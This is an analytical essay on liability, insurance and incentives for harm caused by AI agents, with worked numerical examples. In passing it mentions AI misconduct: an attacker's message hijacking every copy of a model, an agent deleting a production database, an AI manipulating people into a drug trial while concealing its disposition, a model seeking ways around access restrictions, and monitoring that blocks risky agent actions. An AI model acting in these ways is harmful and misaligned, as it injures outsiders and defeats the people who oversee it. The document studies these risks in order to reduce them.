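Some tort theorists object to this whole approach. Keating cites George Fletcher, who insists that liability must depend on what people have done and not on who they are, and Ernest Weinrib, who considers insurance irrelevant to the relationship between injurer and victim. Keating accepts Fletcher's principle but answers that the business has done something by choosing to run the activity that produced the risk. This answer works well for a deployer but is harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, because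 the model is used in so many activities that one could call almost any accident characteristic of it.

Keating reports a study by James Henderson of American product liability decisions. It found that judges who gave policy reasons relied on fairness more often than on efficiency, but had more difficulty showing why fairness supported the result.

The fairness argument is also little help in choosing between developer and deployer, since both benefit from the agent. A New Jersey court that Keating quotes wanted to divide the cost of product accidents among the makers and distributors who profit from selling a product and the buyers who profit from using it. In the agent example, strict liability on the developer comes close to this, because the price of every deployment rises by about $5,000. Strict liability on deployers would do so only if they insured. Without insurance, around five of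 them would pay $1 million each in an average year, while the others, who took the same risk for the same kind of benefit, would pay nothing.

The deep-pocket argument is the weakest of the three. Besides Friendly's objection, Geistfeld notes the standard economic view that taxes can move money from rich to poor at lower cost than liability rules can. The argument may also place the loss on the wrong defendant, because a developer's wealth is no reason to make it pay for a loss that a careless deployer caused.

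### Why a shared loss hurts less

The deep-pocket and spreading arguments both rest on Calabresi's assumption that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, which economists call declining marginal utility. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, gives the example of a person who earns $70,000 a year and has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $500, but the person would pay up to $583 to avoid the risk, because a $50,000 loss would take dollars they need badly. The extra $83 is the risk premium, which they would pay just to escape the uncertainty. Franzoni assumes fairly mild risk aversion, with a coefficient of 0.3, while published estimates run from about 0.2 to 4.5.

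Suppose 1,000 such people agree to share their losses equally, and that one person's loss does not make another's more likely. Each still expects to pay $500. But the variance of each person's share, a measure of how widely it can differ from $500, falls to a thousandth of its former level. For small risks, the risk premium is roughly half the variance times the coefficient of risk aversion, divided by income, so here it is about five cents. Sharing removes nearly all of the secondary cost and none of the primary cost. It does this without a deep pocket, since everyone in the group has the same income.

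The same arithmetic applies to the developer and its 1,000 deployers. Before anybody takes precautions, a deployer that bears its own losses has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $1 million, and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $99,500, roughly ten times as much.

If the developer bears the losses from all 1,000 deployments and the failures are independent, the standard deviation of its total is

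$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

The standard deviation of yearly losses is less than a third of the expected $10 million. Yearly losses would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. The developer could add $10,000 to the yearly price of each deployment, keep a modest reserve and pay every victim. With 100,000 deployments, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the expected loss.

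On these assumptions, the developer spreads losses far better than any single deployer. It is less clearly better than an insurer that covers all 1,000 deployers, because the insurer pools the same losses. The developer's main advantage over the insurer is that it already bills every deployer, so nobody has to sell and administer 1,000 policies.

### When one flaw strikes every deployment

Deployers that use the same model also share its flaws. An update might make every copy misread the same instruction, or an attacker might find a message that takes control of any copy that reads it. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 deployments fail at once and a 99% chance that none do. The expected loss is still $10 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

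Most cases would lie between independence and this extreme. If every pair of deployments has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times what it would be under independence.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer, for its own agent | $10,000 | $99,500 |
| Developer, independent failures | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| Developer, correlation of 0.01 | $10 million | $10.4 million |
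| Developer, one flaw strikes every deployment | $10 million | $99.5 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the developer's standard deviation. Adding customers then helps very little, because the standard deviation cannot fall below about 99% of the expected loss however many deployments there are. If losses are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is ten times the expected loss, the same ratio as for a single deployer, so pooling achieves nothing and the developer bears one deployer's risk at a thousand times the scale.

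The developer would also find it harder to spread a $1 billion loss. Adding $10,000 to the price of each deployment raises $10 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take a century. If the flaw caused the loss after five years, the developer would have collected $50 million. If it tried to raise prices afterwards, customers could move to a competitor whose model lacked the flaw. Shareholders can absorb the loss if the company is worth much more than $1 billion and they hold many other investments. An insurer can absorb it by pooling it with unrelated risks such as storms and shipwrecks, but not by covering more users of the same model.

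How well a party can spread a correlated loss depends more on the size of its capital and the variety of its other risks than on how many customers it has. If the law divides a $1 billion loss among a thousand deployers, some will have the assets or insurance to pay their share. A small developer might be much less able to absorb the loss than the deployers would be together, while a very large one might be more able.

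The cheapest-cost-avoider test gives a different answer in this case. The developer is best able to find and repair a flaw in every copy of a model, while a deployer may never have seen the flaw before it causes harm. The argument for holding the developer liable as the preventer is therefore strongest for the same losses that it may be unable to spread. One response is to keep the developer liable, so that it has an incentive to prevent the harm, and require it to arrange capital or insurance from outside its own business.

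### Logue's case for enterprise liability

Enterprise liability makes a business pay for its typical accidents even when it is not at fault. The rationale is both to prevent accidents and to spread losses. Its supporters need to explain why victims should not simply insure themselves. Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, offered an explanation based on how insurers price that coverage.

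First-party insurance, such as health insurance, covers people against their own injury or loss. Health insurers rarely adjust premiums for which products customers buy, how many they buy, or how carefully they use them. Someone who buys a dangerous power tool pays the same premium as someone who buys a safe one, and the other policyholders share the cost of the extra injuries. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay more for safer products, so manufacturers have little reason to offer them.

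Calabresi had described the general problem in 1970. Hanson and Logue complained that later economists worried about insured injurers but overlooked insured victims, perhaps because they were thinking of car insurance, which separates risky customers from safe ones reasonably well. They proposed a severe remedy in which manufacturers would be liable for all product injuries, could not escape liability by contract and could not defend themselves by showing that the victim had been careless.

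They argued chiefly against George Priest, who wanted manufacturers to pay only when negligent. Priest thought people could insure themselves more efficiently than manufacturers could insure them. Keating records one of his reasons, which is that a health policy can include copayments, which leave patients with part of the bill, but liability for damages cannot.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a 2026 article, applies the earlier theory to AI and limits it. For physical injuries from systems such as driverless cars, medical AI and robots, manufacturers and deployers would pay for every injury that arises from the system's use, regardless of fault. Logue sets three conditions for such a rule:

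- The AI enterprise is the cheapest cost avoider among the parties that liability can actually influence.
- Consumers do not respond to the risk, both because they misjudge it and because their health and disability insurers do not charge them for using AI products.
- The risk that remains after precautions is idiosyncratic, meaning that it strikes people separately, and insurable, so that it is reasonable to make the enterprise include insurance in its price.

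When all three conditions hold, Logue expects enterprise liability to deter accidents better than negligence does, spread losses more fairly and give firms stronger reasons to invent safer products. Logue sketches a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation, the American system that pays for workplace injuries regardless of fault. A schedule would set benefits for both financial losses and harms such as pain. An agency would decide claims, and victims would lose the right to sue under state tort law for injuries the statute covered. Courts could also use the conditions to move gradually in the same direction without a statute.

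Logue does not extend the scheme to financial and legal AI. An AI investment adviser's developer may well be the cheapest avoider of careless advice or a botched transaction, and for those harms Logue would rely on existing law: a heightened duty of care, a duty of loyalty to the client and strict liability for failing to execute an instruction properly. But when the market falls, even excellent advice loses money for many clients at once. Enterprise liability would make the adviser guarantee clients against losses that it cannot control and no insurer can pool.

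This line is sensible for investment losses but fits AI agents less well, because physical harms can also be correlated and financial losses can be independent. A faulty update could make 100,000 cars brake wrongly on the same morning, causing correlated physical harm. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the financial loss may be unrelated to any other. If insurability is what matters, a compensation statute would need a limit or a public backstop for the braking failure, and there would be little reason to exclude the invoice loss.

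The condition about consumers also needs adapting for outsiders, who do not respond to the risk because they never chose the product, whatever their health insurers charge. This strengthens the case for liability, but the reason is that outsiders had no chance to bargain, not Logue's point about premiums. The three conditions do not show how to divide liability between manufacturers and deployers, since "the AI enterprise" can include both.

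### Paying twice for the same injury

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) uses first-party insurance to argue against strict liability. His view matters in practice because he is the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and courts often consult the institute's statements of the law.

Many scholars favour strict enterprise liability for AI because its decisions are so opaque that victims could seldom prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld replies that they have left out the cost of insurance. Many injured people already pay for health insurance. If AI companies become strictly liable, their liability insurers will cover the same injuries, and the public will pay for this second layer of insurance through higher prices. Strict liability might reduce accidents and still leave people worse off, if the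 extra insurance costs them more than the extra safety is worth.

The running example helps show when this objection succeeds. Suppose every outsider has first-party insurance and nobody can prove negligence. Without strict liability, the developer therefore does not invest in alignment, and the outsiders' insurers handle claims for $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer invests $2 million and the harm falls to $5 million, but the victim's insurer and the developer's insurer both handle each claim, so insurers again handle $10 million of claims in total. If both kinds of insurance have the same overheads, strict liability does not raise administrative costs, and the investment still produces its full $3 million gain.

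However, Franzoni reports that administration takes 30–40% of the premium in most insurance markets, or 43 to 67 cents for every dollar the insurer pays out. Liability claims often need lawyers, so they probably cost more to handle than health claims. If they cost 60 cents more per dollar, the $3 million gain would disappear.

Geistfeld's objection is much stronger if the developer would have invested anyway, from fear of a negligence claim or to protect its reputation. Strict liability would then add a second round of administrative costs, roughly $2.1 million to $3.3 million a year, for $5 million of harm, and its only benefit would be to discourage the least valuable deployments. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much safety strict liability adds to what negligence already provides, and Geistfeld's argument does not include an estimate of this.

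Franzoni's formal model offers partial support. Traynor assumed that manufacturers could insure against injuries more easily than victims could. Franzoni finds it plausible that victims can now insure more cheaply. If so, the best strict liability rule would pay them less than their full loss. But the model also gives a reason for more care, because a precaution that reduces harm also saves the cost of insuring against that harm. A court applying the Hand formula should count both the harm avoided and the insurance cost saved.

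Logue's theory partly answers Geistfeld. Health insurance may be the cheaper way to pay for an injury, but it gives nobody a reason to buy or build a safer AI product. A statute with scheduled benefits and no lawsuits should also have lower overheads than ordinary liability, though it would duplicate health cover unless somebody coordinated the two. If the statute paid only what the victim's own insurance did not, the duplication would end, but AI companies would escape part of the cost and have less incentive to build safer products. Giving health insurers recourse, the right to recover their payments from the AI company, would preserve that incentive but also the expense of handling each claim twice.

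Logue's point about premiums and Geistfeld's point about duplication apply best to bodily injuries. An agent that sends payments and changes files is more likely to cause other kinds of loss. Health insurance does not pay for a cancelled booking or a breached database, so there may be no first-party cover for liability insurance to duplicate. Businesses may have some protection under their commercial policies, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that insurers expressly cover some AI losses, exclude others and leave many unclear. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the market to fill the need, as it has for earlier kinds of liability. Until it does, an outsider whose data an agent has destroyed may have only the firms that built and used the agent to spread the loss.

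## How insurance and limited assets weaken the incentive to prevent harm

A firm can pay for the harm its agents do only if it has insurance or enough money of its own. Insurance and a shortage of money can both weaken the firm's incentive to prevent that harm. In the running example, a strictly liable developer spends $2 million a year on alignment because the work saves it $5 million in damages. If an insurer pays the damages, or if the developer would go bankrupt long before paying them in full, the developer saves less by doing the work and may not do it.

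### When an insurer pays

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the developer buys insurance that covers all of its liability, at a premium equal to the expected losses. If the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, spending $2 million on alignment saves the developer nothing.

Insurers commonly respond with experience rating, which means setting a premium partly by the insured party's own record of losses. A simple version is

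premium = (1 − z) × class average + z × own expected losses.

The class is a group of similar policyholders, and z ranges from 0, where everyone in the class pays the same premium, to 1, where each pays for its own expected losses. The alignment work cuts the developer's expected losses from $10 million to $5 million, so its premium falls by 5z million dollars. The developer will invest only if that saving exceeds the work's $2 million cost, so z must be above 0.4. A deployer that supervises its agent spends $4,000 to cut its expected losses by $5,000, so supervision saves it money only if z is above 0.8.

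These thresholds assume that one firm's losses hardly affect the class average. Because there are few developers of leading models, each one affects the average more, which lowers the thresholds slightly. If five equal developers made up the class, one developer's investment would lower the average by $1 million, and z would have to exceed only 0.25.

A harder problem is that insurers have to estimate expected losses, usually from past claims. The developer's customers cause about ten harmful incidents a year, so a fall to five would show up in its record fairly soon. But if supervision cuts a deployer's annual chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, 95% of supervised deployers will go ten years without a claim, and so will 90% of unsupervised ones. An insurer therefore has little reason to give a deployer's record much weight. The same is true of a developer whose main risk is a correlated loss,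 where one flaw causes harm across every deployment at once, because it could be careless for decades without a claim.

The insurer could instead make the developer pay part of each loss. If the developer had to pay more than 40% of every claim, it would invest even if z were 0. But it would then carry much of the risk it had bought insurance to avoid.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all a court can take.

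Suppose a deployer has only $300,000 and faces a 1% yearly risk of causing $1 million in harm. Its expected payment is $3,000 instead of $10,000. Supervision that halves the risk would save the deployer $1,500 but cost $4,000, so it doesn't supervise, even though supervision would have prevented $5,000 of expected harm.

A developer can be in the same position on a larger scale. Suppose it has $200 million and faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion correlated loss. Alignment work that costs $2 million would halve this chance and prevent $5 million of expected harm. But the developer's own expected payment would fall only from $2 million to $1 million, so it doesn't do the work either. The developer could easily pay for the ten or so separate $1 million losses of an ordinary year, so it is judgment-proof only for the correlated loss.

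Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes due care is not liable under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. In the example, a firm needs half as much in assets under negligence before it will take the precaution.

| Firm and precaution | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed under negligence |
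|---|---|---|
| Deployer, supervision at $4,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer, alignment at $2 million | $400 million | $200 million |

The developer with $200 million would just break even under negligence. But negligence has this advantage only if a court can determine how much alignment work was enough, and it still lets careful firms run too many agents.

Firms with few assets also have little reason to insure voluntarily. The deployer with $300,000 in assets would pay about $10,000 a year for full cover, and $7,000 of that would go toward losses the victim would otherwise bear.

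The largest AI companies have far more assets than the developer in this example, so limited assets probably weaken their incentive to prevent harm only when potential losses reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. An ordinary lawsuit is large enough to have this effect on a small deployer.

### Making insurance compulsory

One remedy is to require firms to carry insurance. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for certain uses of AI. The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026).

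Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if insurers can tell who is careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. If better training for its operators would not lower the premium, the insured utility has no reason to pay for it. Without insurance, the utility would have some reason to pay for the training, because it could lose its $200 million in an accident.

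The developer with $200 million gains $1 million from alignment work if it is uninsured and $5z million if it is fully insured. Requiring it to insure therefore weakens its incentive when z is below 0.2. When z is between 0.2 and 0.4, insurance strengthens the incentive, but not enough for the developer to invest. It invests when z is above 0.4. For the deployer with $300,000, insurance strengthens the incentive when z is above 0.3, but the deployer supervises only when z is above 0.8.

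Even a flat premium would help. The insurer would compensate outsiders who were harmed, and the deployer would pay $10,000 a year for its agent's expected harm instead of $3,000, so it would give up an agent worth little to it.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares compulsory insurance with a minimum asset requirement, which lets only firms with enough assets carry on the activity. A $1 million requirement would shut out a small firm that values an agent at $50,000 a year, although the agent's expected harm is only $10,000. Compulsory insurance would let that firm use the agent for a premium it could afford. But when insurers cannot observe how careful firms are, the asset requirement can work better because it does not make firms less careful. Shavell also shows that the best asset requirement is below the full possible harm. A firm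 that could pay for nearly all of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, and excluding such firms loses more than it gains.

### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

A law can compel firms to buy insurance only if insurers sell it, and in 2026 many American insurers sought to exclude AI losses from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers applied to state regulators that year for permission to do so. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was used. AIG obtained permission for exclusions but had no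 current plans to use them.

Policyholders may not notice the change. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns insurance brokers that the exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most of their clients have not checked for them. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, but the regulatory filings support her claim.

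An insurance exclusion restores the full incentive to prevent harm only if the firm can pay for the harm, because it then bears the loss itself. A firm without enough assets becomes judgment-proof, and the outsider it harms may get very little. The firm may not recover much from the developer under their contract either. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A deployer that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year could therefore recover at most $20,000 of a $1 million loss.

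Some insurers have been adding cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Two specialists, Armilla, which is backed by the Lloyd's market in London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, followed in 2025. Leung and colleagues count 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover AI losses, but their count is based on insurers' public descriptions, not on the claims insurers have paid. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

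The amounts of cover are small for a large developer. CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist policies at $25–50 million per customer, and cites a report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Insurers could probably absorb one very large loss at one company, but an executive at the insurance broker Aon explained that they fear an error by one AI provider that produces 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

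Abraham and Sharkey think the pessimism is misplaced. They argue that many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that express cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. The exclusions are eroding the cover in existing policies. Growth in express cover seems plausible for separate, moderate losses, since businesses want to buy it. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers cited by CSIS, more than 90% said they needed cover against AI threats. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS observes that insurers still had no reliable way to verify their customers' security. If AI insurance grows in the same way, it will compensate more victims but may still have a low z.

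### Pricing an agent by what it does

An insurer that can see what an agent does can set premiums without waiting for claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the premium on the agent's trace, the log of its actions. The method scores each action, mainly by whether anyone could reverse it and how much it could affect. It then combines the scores with the customer's exposed assets and the policy's terms to estimate the loss. For example, deleting a production database adds a great deal to the expected claim, and reading a file adds nothing.

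In a test on 25,000 simulated tasks, charging everyone who used the same product one price produced an average error of $17,700 per task. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Pricing by trace and customer reduced the average error to $569.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the losses were simulated, as there are no real claim histories for AI agents. When Xu and colleagues tested their risk score on 5,000 real logs of coding agents, it was only moderately good at ranking risky runs above safe ones, with a result of 0.637 where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

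Accurate prices prevent harm only if somebody responds to them. Using the traces to decide when to stop an agent or ask for human review was more useful for prevention. On 1,000 real coding traces, these controls reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to sell something similar. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026), it plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and bear the remaining risk. A firm that both watches the agent and pays for its mistakes has a good reason to watch carefully. However, the $10 million it has raised would cover only ten of the $1 million losses in the running example, so Harbor will need much more capital.

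Basing premiums on an agent's logs would strengthen the incentive to supervise agents more than the incentive to align them. Xu and colleagues find that an insurer can learn the right price only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, and the deployer usually chooses both. A deployer that used the logs to prove it had supervised its agent could earn the full $5,000 reduction in its premium. The developer would benefit only if insurers also charged less for agents built on safer models. Xu and colleagues would add limits, reinsurance or a public backstop for a flaw that many deployments share.

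### Insurers as safety regulators

Supporters of compulsory insurance often hope that insurers will regulate risk as well as price it. In an article published by the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators have no particular advantage in acquiring the information that regulation requires and are not paid according to their performance, whereas an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. CSIS gives the example of fire safety in the United States, where fire insurers founded the private body that drafts many of the codes. Insurers reinforce those codes by setting prices that reflect how strictly each community enforces them.

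The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that this gives insurers credit for reducing a problem that insurance creates. Insurance makes people less careful, and inspections or experience rating restore some of that care. An insurer would count as a regulator only if it reduced harm below what it would be if nobody had insurance.

Suppose z is 0.3 in the running example. A developer that could pay all of its damages gains $5 million from alignment work without insurance and $1.5 million with it. Insurance therefore makes this developer less likely to invest, even though its insurer rewards safety. The developer with $200 million and a possible $1 billion loss gains $1 million without insurance and $1.5 million with it, so insurance strengthens its incentive. Abraham and Schwarcz's objection is therefore stronger for solvent firms than for judgment-proof ones, although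 neither developer would invest with insurance at this z.

Insurers could also fund safety research, press for stricter laws or advise customers on preventing losses. Trout (*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, 2024) accepts that competition usually discourages insurers from doing so, because rivals can copy the research or advice and customers who dislike an insurer's safety demands can leave. But Trout argues that catastrophic AI risks would be different, because insurers would have to pool their capital to cover them and the law would make the insurance compulsory. With hardly any competition, insurers would keep the benefit of their research and customers would be unable to switch to a less demanding insurer.

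Trout's evidence comes from American nuclear power, where a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells liability cover and sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects them. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive lost his job.

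That is good evidence that private inspection can work, but it is less clear that insurance was the reason. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. Nuclear inspectors had established engineering to check against. An insurer can check an AI developer's security and monitoring, but existing tests may not show whether the model will behave as intended in untested situations.

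### The nuclear model of liability

Trout would apply the rest of the nuclear model to developers of the most advanced AI models. The regime would cover only "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for these events, up to a fixed maximum, and would have to carry insurance for this liability. Its liability would be exclusive, so nobody else in the chain would owe outsiders anything.

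Trout gives an argument for compulsory insurance that applies even to developers that could pay for the harm they cause. The developers that most underestimate the risks may grow fastest, because they spend less on avoiding them. Premiums would make these developers pay now for losses they don't expect.

Trout argues that a limit on liability need not favor developers. Bankruptcy already limits what they pay, so a higher limit backed by insurance would make them pay more. In the running example, suppose the developer insures against the $1 billion loss and its premium fully reflects its care. With a limit of $500 million, halving the 1% risk saves it $2.5 million, enough to justify the $2 million of alignment work. Without insurance, it saved only $1 million. But because of the limit, the developer would still not do work that cost $4 million and halved the risk, even though preventing $5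 million of expected harm would make that work worth doing for society.

Trout thinks this matters little once the limit is very high, say $200 billion, because developers would respond to a higher limit more by cutting back their activity than by taking greater care. Weil, who disagrees about the purpose of the law, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a limit makes sense if liability exists mainly to compensate victims, but not if it exists to prevent catastrophes. Weil adds that nuclear regulators could fall back on safety rules they knew would work, but nobody yet knows how to write such rules for advanced AI.

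A separate drawback of exclusive liability is that it leaves deployers with no reason to supervise, although it lowers premiums by sparing insurers from covering the same event at several firms. Trout relies on research finding that the operator's role shrinks as systems become more autonomous. That seems right for a flaw hidden in the model, but it is less convincing if a deployer caused the catastrophe by giving an untested agent control of a power grid.

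Private insurers could not supply cover on the scale that Trout envisages, so the state would probably have to provide some of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, divides the cost of an accident: insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper credits this arrangement with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and recommends a similar one for AI.

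A free government guarantee would also create moral hazard. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), therefore proposes that the government charge developers for the guarantee and return the money to the industry to fund research that reduces the risk. CSIS supports preparing a backstop but points out that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors at known sites under one federal regulator. Firms use the same AI model in thousands of unrelated businesses, which makes the insured event much harder to define.

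### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would be too large for any insurer, and the worst would leave no working court in which to sue. Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that shows it could have caused a far greater one. The developer would pay compensation for the smaller harm plus punitive damages for the risk of the greater one. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A more capable system with the same disposition might have hidden that disposition until it could do something worse.

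Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a near miss will occur in about 1% of years. Punitive damages of $1 billion for each near miss would make the developer's expected payment equal to the expected harm. If there are only 10 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that the proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

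*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* doubts that courts could easily find harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks. Even if they could, a developer might train its model to avoid the visible near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this danger and suggests basing damages on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the greater risk. The principle is sensible, but a court would have to estimate that reduction, which AI researchers cannot yet measure.

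A court can also act on a near miss only if there is a victim who can sue. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records. The breach may be the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but with so little harm to compensate, the case might never reach a court.

### Companies that hold an agent's assets

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose giving agents something to lose through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would carry a secure digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the company and its owners.

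Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems running the company to avoid causing harm, because paying damages would use up resources they need for their goals. Even systems that don't care about the law would have this incentive, but only if they have lasting goals that depend on the company's money. An agent that someone starts up to book a gym class and shuts down a minute later may have no such goals.

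An A-corp could also be judgment-proof. With $300,000 in assets, it would have the same weak incentive as a deployer with $300,000, and its owner could choose to give it much less. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but fault would again be difficult to prove. The law could instead require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, but Shavell found drawbacks in both requirements.

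The certificates might be useful even if the agents did not respond to incentives. An insurer that knew which company was behind each action could keep a record for each company and base premiums on it. But an owner could escape a bad record by closing the company and opening another.

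## When liability pays for alignment research

In the running example, a developer can buy alignment for $2 million with a known result. Running a standard set of safety tests before release is a little like that. But finding out why a model looks for ways around access restrictions, and how to train it not to, is research, and the incentives for research differ from those for ordinary care.

A deployer must pay for supervision for each agent it runs. Alignment research costs the developer the same whether the model has ten deployments or ten thousand, and it protects all of them. It may also protect rivals' customers if the developer publishes its results or its researchers change jobs. Research is also hard to observe. A court can usually establish whether an employee was watching an agent when it deleted a database, but it would struggle to say whether a research programme was large enough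 or aimed at the right problem.

### How much of the loss the developer must bear

Let n be the number of deployments, h the harm when one of them goes wrong, a the developer's yearly spending on alignment, and p(a) the resulting chance of harm in each deployment. The total cost to society is a + n·h·p(a). A developer that pays only a share s of the harm has a cost of a + s·n·h·p(a). Each cost is lowest when another dollar of research saves exactly one dollar. For society, that happens when

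n·h·(−p′(a)) = 1,

and for the developer when

s·n·h·(−p′(a)) = 1.

The term −p′(a) is how much one more dollar of research reduces the chance of harm. It normally shrinks as spending grows, because the developer does the most productive research first. A developer that bears less than the whole loss therefore stops spending too early.

In the example, $2 million of research prevents $5 million of harm, so the developer does it if s is above 40%. With 10,000 deployments, the same research prevents $50 million of harm, so s only has to be above 4%. More deployments don't lower the threshold for supervision, which still requires each deployer to bear over 80% of its own loss.

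These figures overstate the incentives of large developers, because a 4% share pays for only the first and most productive research. Suppose the developer can do further rounds of research, each costing $2 million and halving the remaining harm.

| Round of research | Share needed with 1,000 deployments | Share needed with 10,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 4% |
| Second | 80% | 8% |
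| Third | Not worth its cost | 16% |
| Fourth | Not worth its cost | 32% |
| Fifth | Not worth its cost | 64% |

With 10,000 deployments, five rounds are worth their cost to society and would cut expected harm from $100 million a year to about $3 million. A developer that bears 10% of the loss would stop after two rounds, leaving $25 million a year in expected harm.

A developer can bear a much smaller share of losses than the legal rule assigns it. Suppose a court would divide each loss equally between developer and deployer, but only half the victims work out that an agent caused their loss, and only half of those sue. The developer then bears 12.5% of losses, which is enough to justify two rounds of research if it has 10,000 deployments but none if it has 1,000. If it also buys full insurance, and only 30% of its premium depends on its own expected losses, its effective share falls below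 4%, and even a developer with 10,000 deployments does no research.

Uncertainty raises the thresholds further. If the first round of research has an even chance of producing nothing, the developer must bear 80% of the loss with 1,000 deployments, or 8% with 10,000, for the round to be worth funding. Daughety and Reinganum (1992), in *Product Safety*, model safety research as repeated sampling, where each attempt produces a design with a random level of safety. A firm with a mediocre design can sell it or pay for another attempt, and it has more reason to try again when it bears more of the loss.

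Small developers are at a disadvantage under any of these rules. For a developer with 100 deployments, the first round would prevent only $500,000 of harm, so it is not worth doing even if the developer bears the whole loss. Strict liability would add $10,000 a year to the price of each of its deployments. The developer with 10,000 deployments could do all five rounds and add only about $1,300 to each. Trout accepts that liability would create new barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect natural monopolies in the industry anyway. Concentration would reduce duplicated research, but an undiscovered flaw would affect more of the economy.

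### When rivals can copy the research

Suppose five developers have 1,000 deployments each, and one of them publishes a technique that works in all five models. The technique prevents $25 million of harm a year, but even a fully liable developer saves only $5 million of that. It will therefore pay for the research if it costs $2 million but not if it costs $8 million, even though the benefit to society would still be about three times the cost.

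Competition can weaken the incentive further. Rivals that copy the technique reduce the damages they owe without having paid for the research. The inventor needs to charge an extra $2,000 per deployment to recover its $2 million, so rivals can undercut it by that amount. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, note that strong intellectual property rights would help a safer firm charge a premium. But if a patent kept the technique out of rival models, the technique would not protect outsiders from harm by those models.

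Galasso and Luo also describe a case in which a large firm may gain by giving its safety features to everyone. If customers cannot tell safe products from dangerous ones, one firm's accident may frighten them away from the whole category. This could apply to AI agents, since few customers can compare how well different models are aligned, but it depends on accidents becoming public.

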